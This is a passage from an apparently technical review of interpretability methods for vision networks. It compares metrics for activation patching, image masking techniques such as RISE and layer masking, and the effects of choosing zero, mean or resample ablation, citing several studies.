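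This problem is likely to be common in image classifiers. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes gives each class 0.001, so removing the object from a photograph can easily leave the target class with almost no probability to lose. Insertion and deletion scores, which usually track the target's probability as pixels are added or removed, have the same problem.

The metric can also change where an effect seems to be. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one subject for another in tests of factual recall, the effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, by contrast, found no significant difference in the information flow revealed by the correct answer's logit, the corrupted answer's logit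 and the difference between them, though this comparison did not include probability. Both studies used language models.

Accuracy is even coarser. It gives no credit to a patch that moves the logit difference from −8 to −0.1, but full credit to one that moves it from −0.1 to 0.1. The top prediction can also stay the same when there is a large shift among the other classes, as *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay* (2025) notes in preferring KL divergence to top predictions. But accuracy is the only metric in the table that directly shows whether the network still gives the right answer.

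### Choosing a contrast class from 1,000

In a matched image pair, the corrupted image supplies the contrast class, just as the changed name does in the sentence. If the two photographs show a corgi and a cat on the same sofa, the obvious metric is the corgi logit minus the cat logit. If the researcher instead removes the corgi and fills the gap with more sofa, the corrupted image has no animal to supply a contrast class.

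One option for the contrast class is the incorrect class with the highest logit in the clean run. For a Pembroke corgi, this might be the Cardigan corgi, a similar breed with its own ImageNet class. The logit difference then mostly measures what distinguishes the two breeds and cancels nearly all the evidence that the animal is a dog. If the contrast class were "revolver", the difference would include most of that evidence, along with evidence for fur, legs and living things. Either choice can be reasonable, but the researcher should make it before seeing the results and keep it for every component tested on that image. Otherwise, two heads may appear to have different effects only because the researcher used different contrast classes.

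Even the obvious metric, the logit difference between the clean and corrupted answers, can miss the model's output after patching. An appendix experiment in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* used a clean image with three objects and a corrupted image with one. Patching the token of the object common to both images changed the count from one to two in some middle layers, but never to three. A metric that subtracted the logit for "one" from the logit for "three" could have recorded this change as partial recovery or missed it entirely.

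Counting only the top class can also understate an intervention's effect when several classes have similar meanings. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) wrote words on photographs to see whether a CLIP model would predict the written word instead of the object. Writing "cat" around the border put the class "tabby, tabby cat" first for 19.7% of images and in the top five for 61.8%. For "poodle", which they matched to "standard poodle", the figures were 15.4% and 54.6%. ImageNet has several other cat classes and two other sizes of poodle, which probably ranked first in many of the remaining cases.

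A remedy is to treat the related classes as a group. For a group G, such as all dog breeds, the combined logit is

L(G) = log Σ exp(z(k)), summed over the classes k in G

and the difference between the values of L for two groups that share no classes is the log-odds between them. If an intervention changes the logits for standard and miniature poodle from (5, 4) to (4, 5), the standard poodle's logit falls by 1, but the poodle group's combined logit stays the same. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses a similar metric for language-model tasks with many correct answers. Where any later year would complete a sentence correctly, it adds up the probabilities of all the correct years and subtracts those of the incorrect ones. The equivalent for images would be the total probability of all dogs minus that of all cats.

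Subtracting the mean logit from the target's logit gives the target's average difference from every class, so no contrast class has to be chosen. It also removes shifts that affect all classes equally. But most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are irrelevant to any given photograph, so the mean reflects little of a change confined to a family of similar classes. If a component raises only the logits of 120 dog breeds, each by 2, the mean rises by 0.24 and the metric for a target breed still rises by 1.76. If only a close rival's logit rises by 2, the metric falls by just 0.002, even if the rival overtakes the target.

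### Why CLIP scores depend on wording and temperature

CLIP's scores depend on how the user words the candidate texts. "A photo of a dog" and "a dog" have different embeddings, so the same change in the image embedding can raise one score more than the other. A text's probability also depends on the other candidates. If "dog" has a probability of 0.9 and the user adds "puppy" with an equal score, the probability of "dog" drops to 0.47, even though the image and the network are unchanged. Adding candidates does not change the difference between the scores for "dog" and "cat".

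Before applying softmax, CLIP divides each similarity s(k) by a number called the temperature, T:

z(k) = s(k) / T

Suppose that the only two texts are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and that a photograph's similarity is 0.28 to the first and 0.25 to the second. With a temperature T of 0.01, close to the value in the original CLIP models, the logits differ by 3 and the dog's probability is 0.95. With T = 1, the logits differ by 0.03 and the probability is 0.51. Probability and KL divergence therefore depend on the temperature, but the normalised score of a logit difference doesn't, because T cancels from the fraction. Researchers who report effects on CLIP need to give both the texts and the temperature. Checking a second set of prompts takes little compute, because researchers can reuse the image embeddings from the patched runs.

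### Networks without a classifier

For DINO and other networks without class scores, the cosine change, 1 − cos(v, v′), measures how far an intervention turned the embedding. For activation patching, cos(v, v_clean) can serve as the metric in the normalised score, which then equals 1 when the patched embedding points in the same direction as the clean one.

The cosine doesn't show what kind of change an intervention made. Turning the dog into a cat could rotate the embedding by the same angle as changing the colour of the sofa. The cosine also ignores the embedding's length, which doesn't affect CLIP's own similarities but could affect a linear classifier trained on DINO embeddings. Some evidence from language models suggests that cosine similarity is a poor guide to behaviour. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers to swap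 between two models, and found that choosing by the cosine similarity of their last layers gave significantly worse results than choosing by KL divergence.

Measuring the change in a chosen feature gives a more specific result. Kim, Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract about 6,600 features from all the layers of vision transformers, from low-level patterns to high-level concepts, including features for curves and positions. A researcher could patch an early head and measure the change in a curve feature, without needing a class called "curve". How well the result can be interpreted depends on the accuracy of the feature's label. The method also applies only to components that come before the feature, and it doesn't show whether later layers use the feature.

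### Target logit or KL divergence?

Żukowska and colleagues chose one of these metrics, which they call the "target logit difference", for their search for circuits in vision transformers. They give no formula for it, but it is most likely the change in the target class's own logit when a connection is removed. They set their thresholds for each target class without mentioning a contrast class, and the gradient-based methods that they compare against use "the target logit". However, they also describe the metric as aligned with the model's decision boundary, which would fit a difference between two classes better, since a single logit does not determine which class the model predicts.

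If the search measures effects by the target class's logit alone, it cannot distinguish a connection that identifies corgis from one that raises the logits of all animals. It may also discard connections that suppress the target class, because removing them raises that logit. This could happen if Żukowska and colleagues used the signed change in the logit rather than its absolute size, but they do not specify which they used.

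They argue against KL divergence because most vision classifiers have no fixed token dictionary, so comparing whole distributions is less closely tied to classification. This argument isn't convincing for the ordinary ImageNet classifier they tested, which has a fixed list of 1,000 classes. It applies better to CLIP, where the distribution depends on the list of texts the image is compared with.

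An appendix compares the two criteria on both networks, using 128 images per run and 15 thresholds per criterion. It presents the results only in a plot of accuracy and sparsity for each target class, without giving accuracies or circuit sizes in the text or identifying which criterion did better. The conceptual argument is therefore still the only written support for the target logit.

The design would also make it hard to interpret a lead for either criterion. For the ImageNet classifier, the 15 KL thresholds run from 0.00000005 to 0.2, a four-million-fold range, while the logit thresholds span a factor of 20, so the KL search may have skipped the most useful thresholds. For CLIP, the highest KL threshold is only 0.00002. Żukowska and colleagues compute CLIP's logits as plain dot products and mention no temperature. If they used none, the probabilities would be almost uniform over the 1,000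 classes, which could explain the tiny thresholds. It would also mean they tested KL divergence on probabilities quite unlike those CLIP normally produces. The plot's caption also refers to circuits for written words, but the text describes circuits for object classes. A fairer test would compare circuits of equal size, found with equally fine thresholds and CLIP's usual temperature.

Żukowska and colleagues sensibly judge the finished circuits by accuracy rather than by the metric used to find them. But they test each single-class circuit only on images of its target class, so a zebra circuit that predicted "zebra" for every image would score 100%. This test needs images of other classes as well.

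### Matching the metric to the question

| Question | Suitable metric | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Why a dog rather than a cat? | Dog logit minus cat logit | Evidence shared by dogs and cats |
| What contributes to recognising any dog? | Combined logit of all dogs minus that of all other classes | Shifts from one breed to another |
| What favours one class over classes in general? | Target logit minus the mean logit | A large gain by one close rival |
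| Does the prediction change in any way? | KL divergence | Which class gained, and equal shifts in all logits |
| Does the network still give the right answer? | Accuracy retained | Changes that leave the top class in place |
| Does the embedding change? | Cosine change | Which property changed |

Some effects cancel whichever metric the researcher chooses. If a patch raises the logit difference by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average is zero, so it helps to look at the spread across images too. Effects can also cancel inside the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes "backup heads" in language models, which take over when another head is ablated. It cites a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. If the ablated head had contributed 1.0 to the logit difference, the logit difference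 would then fall by only 0.3, and even a well-chosen metric would make the head look much less important than it normally is.

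## Hiding parts of the input image

One of the oldest ways to test what a vision network depends on is to cover part of the image and see whether the output changes. Unlike reading out a layer, this is an intervention, so it can show that a prediction depends on a region. It also needs no access to the network's internals. Choosing what to put over the region is difficult, because a black or grey square is also part of the input and can itself affect the output.

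### Sliding a grey square

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes moving a grey square across a photograph and running a CNN on the image at each position. Zeiler and Fergus mapped the probability of the correct class for each position of the square, showing the regions that most affected it. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top class became "tennis ball". They took these maps as evidence that the network locates the object rather than relying on its surroundings, though they showed only three examples.

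Covering the image with a smaller square gives a sharper map but may leave enough of the dog visible that the prediction doesn't change. Covering one place at a time can also miss redundant evidence. If the image contains two cats, the model may still predict "cat" when either one is covered.

### Hiding random combinations of regions

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid many regions at once. Their method fills a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros at random, enlarges it to the size of the image with smooth transitions, and shifts it by a random distance. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens about half of it. After N runs with different masks, the importance of pixel λ is

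S(λ) = 1 / (N · E[M]) · Σ f(I ⊙ M(i)) · M(i, λ)

where f is the probability of the class, I the image, M(i) the i-th mask, M(i, λ) its value at the pixel, ⊙ pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] the average mask value, here 0.5. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, this is the average prediction over the masks that leave the pixel visible, if one ignores the smoothing. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks per image for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, so the method is slow.

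Suppose a photograph shows two cats and a cushion, and each of the three is visible in half of the masks, independently of the others. The score is 1 if the visible parts contain enough evidence for the network and 0 otherwise.

| What the network needs | Drop when one cat is covered | RISE value of each cat | RISE value of the cushion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cat | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Both cats | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

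RISE ranks the cats above the cushion in both cases, whereas covering one object at a time shows no effect in the first. But the gap between cat and cushion is 0.25 in both rows, so the RISE map alone does not show whether the evidence is duplicated. The cushion's value is also well above zero even though the cushion has no effect, so only differences between values within a map are informative.

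### Insertion and deletion scores

RISE, the sliding square and many gradient-based methods produce attribution maps, which rank pixels by importance. To compare such maps, Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores. For the deletion score, they remove pixels, starting with the most important, and track the probability of the class. For the insertion score, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the probability curve. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

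The following made-up curves compare two maps of one photograph. The areas come from joining the five points with straight lines.

| Share of pixels changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
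| Insertion, map B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Map A is better on both scores. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.142 and 0.662 for a sliding square.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different reference values for the two scores. For insertion they used a blurred background, because restoring an oval region on a plain one could make the classifier predict "balloon". The blurred background has fewer sharp edges and gave every method a higher score. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They described the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible, which is questionable for a test of evidence because a black square can fool a classifier without covering anything important.

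### How masking pushes a CNN towards "crossword puzzle"

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the squares in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. To remove a square, they blacked it out for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding token for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

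When half of an image's squares were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions often changed even when the least salient squares were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions were far from the original class in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread almost evenly across classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

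Jain and colleagues call this systematic distortion missingness bias. They found much the same effect in other CNNs, and when they replaced black with the dataset's mean colour, random colours or random pixels. Blurring reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Blurring also left some information in the image, since a person could still roughly identify the class of many completely blurred photographs.

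The bias also affects explanations built from masked images. LIME, a popular attribution method, hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which regions are visible. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different masking colours. For ResNet-50, the regions ranked most important under different colours agreed only slightly more than random selections would. Blacking out LIME's highest-ranked regions also changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as blacking out random ones. For ViT-S with deleted tokens, LIME's ranking clearly did better than a random one.

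The main comparison changes both the network and the method of hiding parts of the image. An appendix separates the two effects by also testing ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. ViT-S was still much less biased than ResNet-50, and deleting tokens instead reduced the bias further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself, at least with the training used here.

### Deleting tokens in a transformer

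To delete part of an image, the researcher removes the tokens for that region after the vision transformer has turned all the patches into tokens and added position embeddings. The remaining tokens pass through the network with their original position embeddings, so the token for a patch in the lower left corner still carries that location. If the region covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues delete the whole token, which hides slightly more than intended.

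Attention masking has the same effect without shortening the sequence. Each attention head assigns weights to all tokens, and these weights add up to 1. Setting the hidden tokens' attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax in every layer makes their weights zero.

A vision transformer can skip parts of an image if their tokens are deleted, but a CNN cannot because its filters need a complete grid. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies but vision transformers with deleted tokens still classify correctly.

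Deleting tokens avoids having to choose a fill colour, but the position embeddings of the remaining tokens still indicate which patches are missing. Deleting only the patches that cover a guitar leaves a guitar-shaped hole, at the resolution of the grid. The attention heads also divide their attention among fewer tokens than in training. Deleting a token removes both its pixels and a place where the network could store information. Vilas and colleagues found class information in background tokens, so deleting one may remove information that attention would have copied there from the object.

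### Carrying the mask through a CNN

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a counterpart for CNNs called layer masking. It passes a mask through the network together with the activations. Before each convolution, the method

1. sets the hidden locations to zero;
2. fills a strip inside the edge of the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters do not respond to an artificial edge;
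3. applies the convolution;
4. updates the mask, counting an output location as visible if any of its inputs was visible.

At the end, the network averages each channel over only the visible locations. The method needs no retraining, and it can hide regions of any shape, not just whole image patches.

Balasubramanian and Feizi removed 16-pixel squares from ImageNet photographs and measured the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve. A larger area means that accuracy falls more slowly as more squares are removed.

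| Way of hiding | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With black or grey squares, removing random parts of the image did more damage than removing the most salient parts first. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the way scattered squares look like a maze or crossword, while salient squares tend to lie together. With layer masking, removing the most salient squares first did the most damage, as expected if the lost evidence caused the damage. The gain from layer masking was smaller for irregular regions that follow the contents of the image, where random removal gave 0.395 with black and 0.551 with layer masking.

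### The shape of the hole

A mask that follows an object's outline can reveal the object. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects with masks of exactly the same shape and recorded ResNet-50's accuracy. They then cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the covered area the same but destroyed the outline. If accuracy stays fairly high under the intact mask, the network may be recognising the outline.

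On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the intact masks and the highest with the rearranged ones, so the mask's outline seems to have helped the network least under this method. Under black and grey masks, accuracy was higher for objects with distinctive outlines, such as sunglasses and obelisks. A researcher could easily misread this as evidence that the network recognises sunglasses from the face around them. The mask's colour can also mislead by causing errors. Under black masks, ResNet-50 often classified the prairie grouse as a black grouse.

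Rearranging the mask also uncovers parts of the object, so the comparison doesn't test shape alone. This matters most for objects that fill the picture, such as pizzas, because any rearrangement exposes part of them.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hidden region with plausible content. This avoids an obvious hole, but it may restore the evidence that researchers meant to remove. In an example from Balasubramanian and Feizi, a dog's snout is hidden, and the most likely completion is another snout. If the prediction does not change, the network may not need the snout, or it could be using the new one. Researchers can reduce this risk by removing the whole dog, which also produces a natural-looking comparison image for activation patching.

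Another option is to train the network on masked images so that they become familiar. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the squares removed from each training image, its predictions became much more stable under masking. The same retraining hardly changed ViT-S. But Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 whose training included grey regions still seemed to use the shape of the mask for sunglasses and megaliths.

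### Retrain the network or fill in the pixels?

Deletion scores have the same problem, since the curve may fall because evidence was lost or because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate the two. ROAR uses an attribution map to remove a share of the pixels, such as the top 30%, from every image in the dataset, then trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones could not replace.

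This requires a lot of training. The comparison in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) took 120 training runs, three for each of eight attribution methods at each of five levels of removal. That was too much computation for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images.

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map is supposed to explain. Suppose the original classifier identifies a zebra by its stripes, and the map correctly highlights them. A network trained on zebras without stripes can learn to use the mane, so its accuracy may stay high and the correct map may get a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about the given model. The paper that proposed ROAR notes that if several features are completely redundant,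 accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

This makes a low ROAR score hard to interpret. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels ranked highest by any of three methods, including the widely used integrated gradients, did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70% of the pixels were gone. The maps may have been poor, or they may have highlighted scattered pixels whose values a new network could infer from their neighbours. The same study found that smoothing the map from its own method improved the score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR consistently gives blurry maps better scores.

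*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD ("remove and debias"), which omits the retraining. It estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. With this filling, the rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining had a rank correlation of 0.84 when removing the most important pixels first and 0.94 when removing the least important first. This agreement shows that ROAD is a good substitute for retraining with the same filling and needs less computation, but both could share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the preference for blurry maps in ROAD as well.

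### No neutral reference value so far

Recent work has clarified the dependence on reference values but has not removed it. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the reference value, as it also did for a vision transformer.

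They also proved that the problem exists even for a linear model, whose output is a sum of pixel values multiplied by weights. Suppose one pixel has value 3 and weight 1, and another has value 1 and weight 2. Setting each to zero changes the output by 3 and 2 respectively, so the first pixel matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 0.5 and 1 on average, so the second matters more. Both rankings are valid because they measure the effects of different interventions. For a linear model, RISE is among the best possible methods when the reference value is zero, which suggests that its good deletion scores come partly from using the same kind of masking as the test.

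Insertion gave more stable rankings, but for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so a map scores well largely by quickly making the picture look normal. About 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to the training data. Picard and colleagues found that all existing reference values, including inpainting, involve a trade-off between removing information and keeping images similar to the training data. With most of them, ResNet-50 made a confident prediction even when the whole image consisted of the reference value.

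They instead optimise an image so that the activations just before the classifier are zero. This image improved the trade-off, but they measure removed information by how far the logits fall. Zero activations reduce the logits to the classifier's constant terms, so the new reference does well on that measure almost by construction.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that transformers avoid the problem. The researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on three sets of medical images and compared the share of images assigned to each class before and after masking. They measured missingness bias as the KL divergence of the shares after masking from the shares before. For example, a shift from half "healthy" and half "tumour" to 90% "healthy" gives 0.37. On one dataset, the bias was 0.170 with black squares, 0.097 with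 the mean colour and 0.150 with attention masking. Retraining on masked images reduced it to between 0.0007 and 0.027 across the three datasets.

This doesn't directly contradict Jain and colleagues, who studied ordinary photographs and a different transformer. Some of the shift may be correct, since a scan with its tumour hidden should look healthier. But Sridhar and colleagues report that the shift persisted when they avoided masking the central squares, where tumours were most likely to be, so hidden tumours probably don't explain all of it. Their results are a good reason to check attention masking on the network and images being studied.

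One proposed fix is to leave the network unchanged and replace its logits z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and vector b are trained so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matches the network's prediction on the clean one. This reduced the bias on the same dataset to 0.0088. The training target is a problem for attribution, because if the mask hides the tumour, the correction is still trained to predict "tumour", which weakens the effect that masking should reveal. The method is also untested on ImageNet, where W and b would contain about a million numbers and could easily overfit.

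Researchers have not settled on a standard procedure. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) sets image patches to zero one by one, while *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred references. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice of reference, but it can hide cases where two references rank the methods in opposite orders. *READ* (2026), which studies video models, reports separate results for mean-coloured regions and deleted tokens, so readers can check whether a conclusion holds for both. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) changes at most 30% of the image, to limit the influence of large masks and unnatural references. Picard and colleagues' results support using only the early steps for deletion, but not for insertion, where the early steps produce the least natural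 images.

### Which region, but not which part of the network

If several ways of hiding a region all change the prediction, and hiding other regions of the same size and shape has little effect, the network very likely depends on that region. An unchanged prediction is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the region, because other regions may contain the same information. Hiding two patches at a time would reveal some of this redundancy, but an image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs to test.

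Masking also doesn't show which layers caused a change in the score. Changing the pixels can alter every layer, so a drop in the "pomeranian" score could come from an early texture detector, a late face detector or both. Recording activations during the masked runs only partly solves this. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and found that the changes in layer 5 were more consistent across the dogs than when they covered random parts. This suggests that layer 5 represents eyes and noses similarly across photographs, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses that information. In another of their photographs, text on a car produced the strongest response in layer 5, while the predicted probability depended most on the wheel.

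Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, add that inserting a single image patch into a blank picture does not reproduce the role it plays among its neighbours. They instead transplant activations from the full photograph, after the network has begun to combine information from several patches.

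## Removing or transplanting activations inside the model

Masking changes the pixels, so every layer processes an altered image. Ablation leaves the image intact and replaces an activation partway through the network, such as the token at the position of a dog's nose after block 8. It therefore tests whether later blocks depend on what the network has stored at that position by then, whereas masking tests whether the network depends on the region's pixels. Ablation also requires a replacement value, and a poor choice can distort the result, just as masking with a black square can.

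### Zero, mean, median or another image

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of images, and median ablation uses the median of each entry, which a few extreme images hardly affect. Resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another image, usually one chosen at random. Suppose one entry of a token has the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 on five reference images. Zero and median ablation both set it to 0, mean ablation sets it to 2, and resample ablation uses one of the five values.

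Zero ablation removes everything a component writes to the residual stream, including what later layers normally receive on almost every input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that this can push relevant later components outside their normal range, even when the zeroed component is irrelevant to the task. In its language-model experiments, circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

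Mean and resample ablation are more selective. As *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* points out, they delete information that varies across the reference set and keep what is constant, so the choice of reference set determines what the experiment tests. For example, a mean over all of ImageNet removes most of the evidence that a token belongs to a dog, while a mean over photographs of dogs keeps that evidence and removes only what distinguishes this dog from the others.

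### Averaging over positions erases position

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compute the mean separately for each token position in a language model. For images, researchers can do the same or take a single mean over all positions. The example below has two images and two positions. The first entry of each token comes from the position embedding, and the second measures how stripy the image patch is.

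| | Left token | Right token |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | (1, 0.8) | (−1, 0) |
| Image B | (1, 0) | (−1, 0.4) |
| Mean per position | (1, 0.4) | (−1, 0.2) |
| Mean over both positions | (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) |

Replacing the left token of image A with the mean for that position changes the second entry, which encodes stripes, from 0.8 to 0.4. The first entry, which encodes position, stays at 1, so an attention head that looks for the left token can still find it. Replacing the token with the mean over both positions also sets the first entry to 0, so the token no longer indicates left or right. If the prediction then changes, the cause could be the missing stripes or the missing position.

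The per-position mean is therefore the better choice for testing content, but it retains the typical layout of the reference photographs. If most of them have their subject in the middle, the mean for a central position will resemble an object's activations more than the mean for a corner will.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied a network that combines attention with Mamba layers, which process the image patches in sequence. They tried both kinds of mean as replacements for the parameters that the Mamba layers compute from their input. A mean over images and positions lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.14 percentage points, and a mean over images alone lowered it by 0.79, so about 30% of the first loss came from removing differences between positions. The effect could be quite different in size for image-patch tokens, which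 Kousar and Zia did not test this way.

### Why masking and ablation can disagree

Before the first block, mean-ablating a token has the same effect as covering its image patch with the average pixels for that position. The network turns pixels into tokens with a linear function, so the mean token at a position is exactly the token for the average patch there.

Masking part of an image and ablating the corresponding tokens can give different results once attention has moved information between positions. Suppose that masking a dog's face changes the prediction, but ablating the face tokens after block 8 does not. By then, attention may have copied enough information about the face into other patch tokens and the CLS token to preserve the prediction, and ablation leaves those copies in place. Masking removes the information before the network can copy it.

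Hiding a patch of grass in an image may not change the dog logit, even though ablating the token at that position lowers it. Vilas and colleagues found class information in background tokens, so the grass token may contain information about the dog. The ablation would then show that the network uses something stored at that position, but not that it relies on the grass.

An ablated token also still receives attention, unlike a deleted one. Suppose the CLS token's attention scores are 2 for a dog token, 0 for a grass token and 0 for itself. The table shows the attention weights after softmax, assuming the zeroed token has a score of 0.

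| | Dog | Grass | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dog token deleted | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dog token set to zero | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Suppose one of three tokens is set to zero but still receives a third of the attention. If it contributes a zero vector, the other two tokens contribute a third less than they would if it had been deleted. In practice, the learned shift in the normalisation layer and other constant terms usually make its contribution nonzero, so the ablated token adds the same vector whatever the image shows.

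### Comparisons of ablation values in vision models

Few published studies directly compare ablation values in vision models. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) compares them on registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no image patch and give the network somewhere to store information about the whole image. The researchers replaced all four registers after every block and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on the final CLS token.

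| Registers replaced with | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unchanged) | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Mean | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Noise with matching mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

The other three replacements show that the classifier needs plausible registers but depends little on what they record about each image. Zero ablation alone would suggest that it depends heavily on that information. Li and Janson had treated the first position in a language model's input similarly, leaving it unablated because it is the same for every input and attention heads may use it when no other token stands out.

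The result is more informative for DINOv2 than for DINOv3. In DINOv2, the three plausible replacements reduced the cosine similarity between the image-patch tokens and their original values to about 0.95. In DINOv3, the similarity stayed at 0.998 or above, so the replacements barely disturbed those tokens. DINOv3's registers may differ little between images.

Parodi and colleagues also zeroed four random image-patch tokens, which reduced accuracy by at most 1 percentage point in the small networks and 2.3 in the larger ones. They concluded that registers are uniquely vulnerable to zeroing. But four tokens are about 2% of the image, and their neighbours probably contain similar information, so this test does not show that zero is a safe reference value for a whole object.

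Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found almost no difference between zero and mean ablation. They ablated a random half of the individual entries in the attention heads' outputs in ViT-B/16, using 1,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 48.7% with either zero or mean ablation, and to 47.7% when they replaced each entry with its most common value. Zero and mean ablation should have similar effects if most entries are centred on zero, as the researchers observed in a language model. Resample ablation reduced accuracy further, to 39.3%, but this may be because the replacement activations came from images of random pixels, which are unfamiliar to the model.

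Kousar and Zia replaced the output of one attention or Mamba layer at a time in the smallest MambaVision network. Even when they resampled from real photographs, accuracy fell by an average of 0.18 percentage points more than with mean ablation. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 layers and significantly less in none.

The size of the change offers a simple explanation. If an activation x has mean μ and variance σ², and x′ is its value on an independent image, then

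E[(x − μ)²] = σ², but E[(x − x′)²] = 2σ²

Resampling typically changes the activation about √2 times as much as mean ablation does. The replacement is a value that the network actually produces, but it can introduce evidence for another class.

Kousar and Zia tested how much damage comes from the size of a change alone. They took the change caused by mean ablation, shuffled its entries and added the result instead. The shuffled change has the same length but no longer matches what the layer computed. In the small MambaVision network, it did nearly as much damage as the real ablation in most layers. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffling, which suggests that the content of those layers mattered. In the first layer, however, shuffling did 10.1 points of damage and real ablation only 1.4, so a shuffled change isn't always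 a mild control. Kousar and Zia also flipped the signs of random entries, which keeps the size of each entry, and got similar results on MambaVision.

The attention layers in the small MambaVision network also showed strong redundancy. Ablating all six together reduced accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from ablating each one separately. Ablating one layer at a time can therefore greatly understate what the group contributes.

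These three studies ablated registers, parts of attention heads and whole layers. None compared several reference values on the tokens of an object in a photograph, which would be most relevant to mapping the parts of an image a network relies on. Until such results exist, it seems sensible to try both a per-position mean and resampling from real photographs, and check whether they lead to the same conclusion.

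### Inserting one image patch into a blank run

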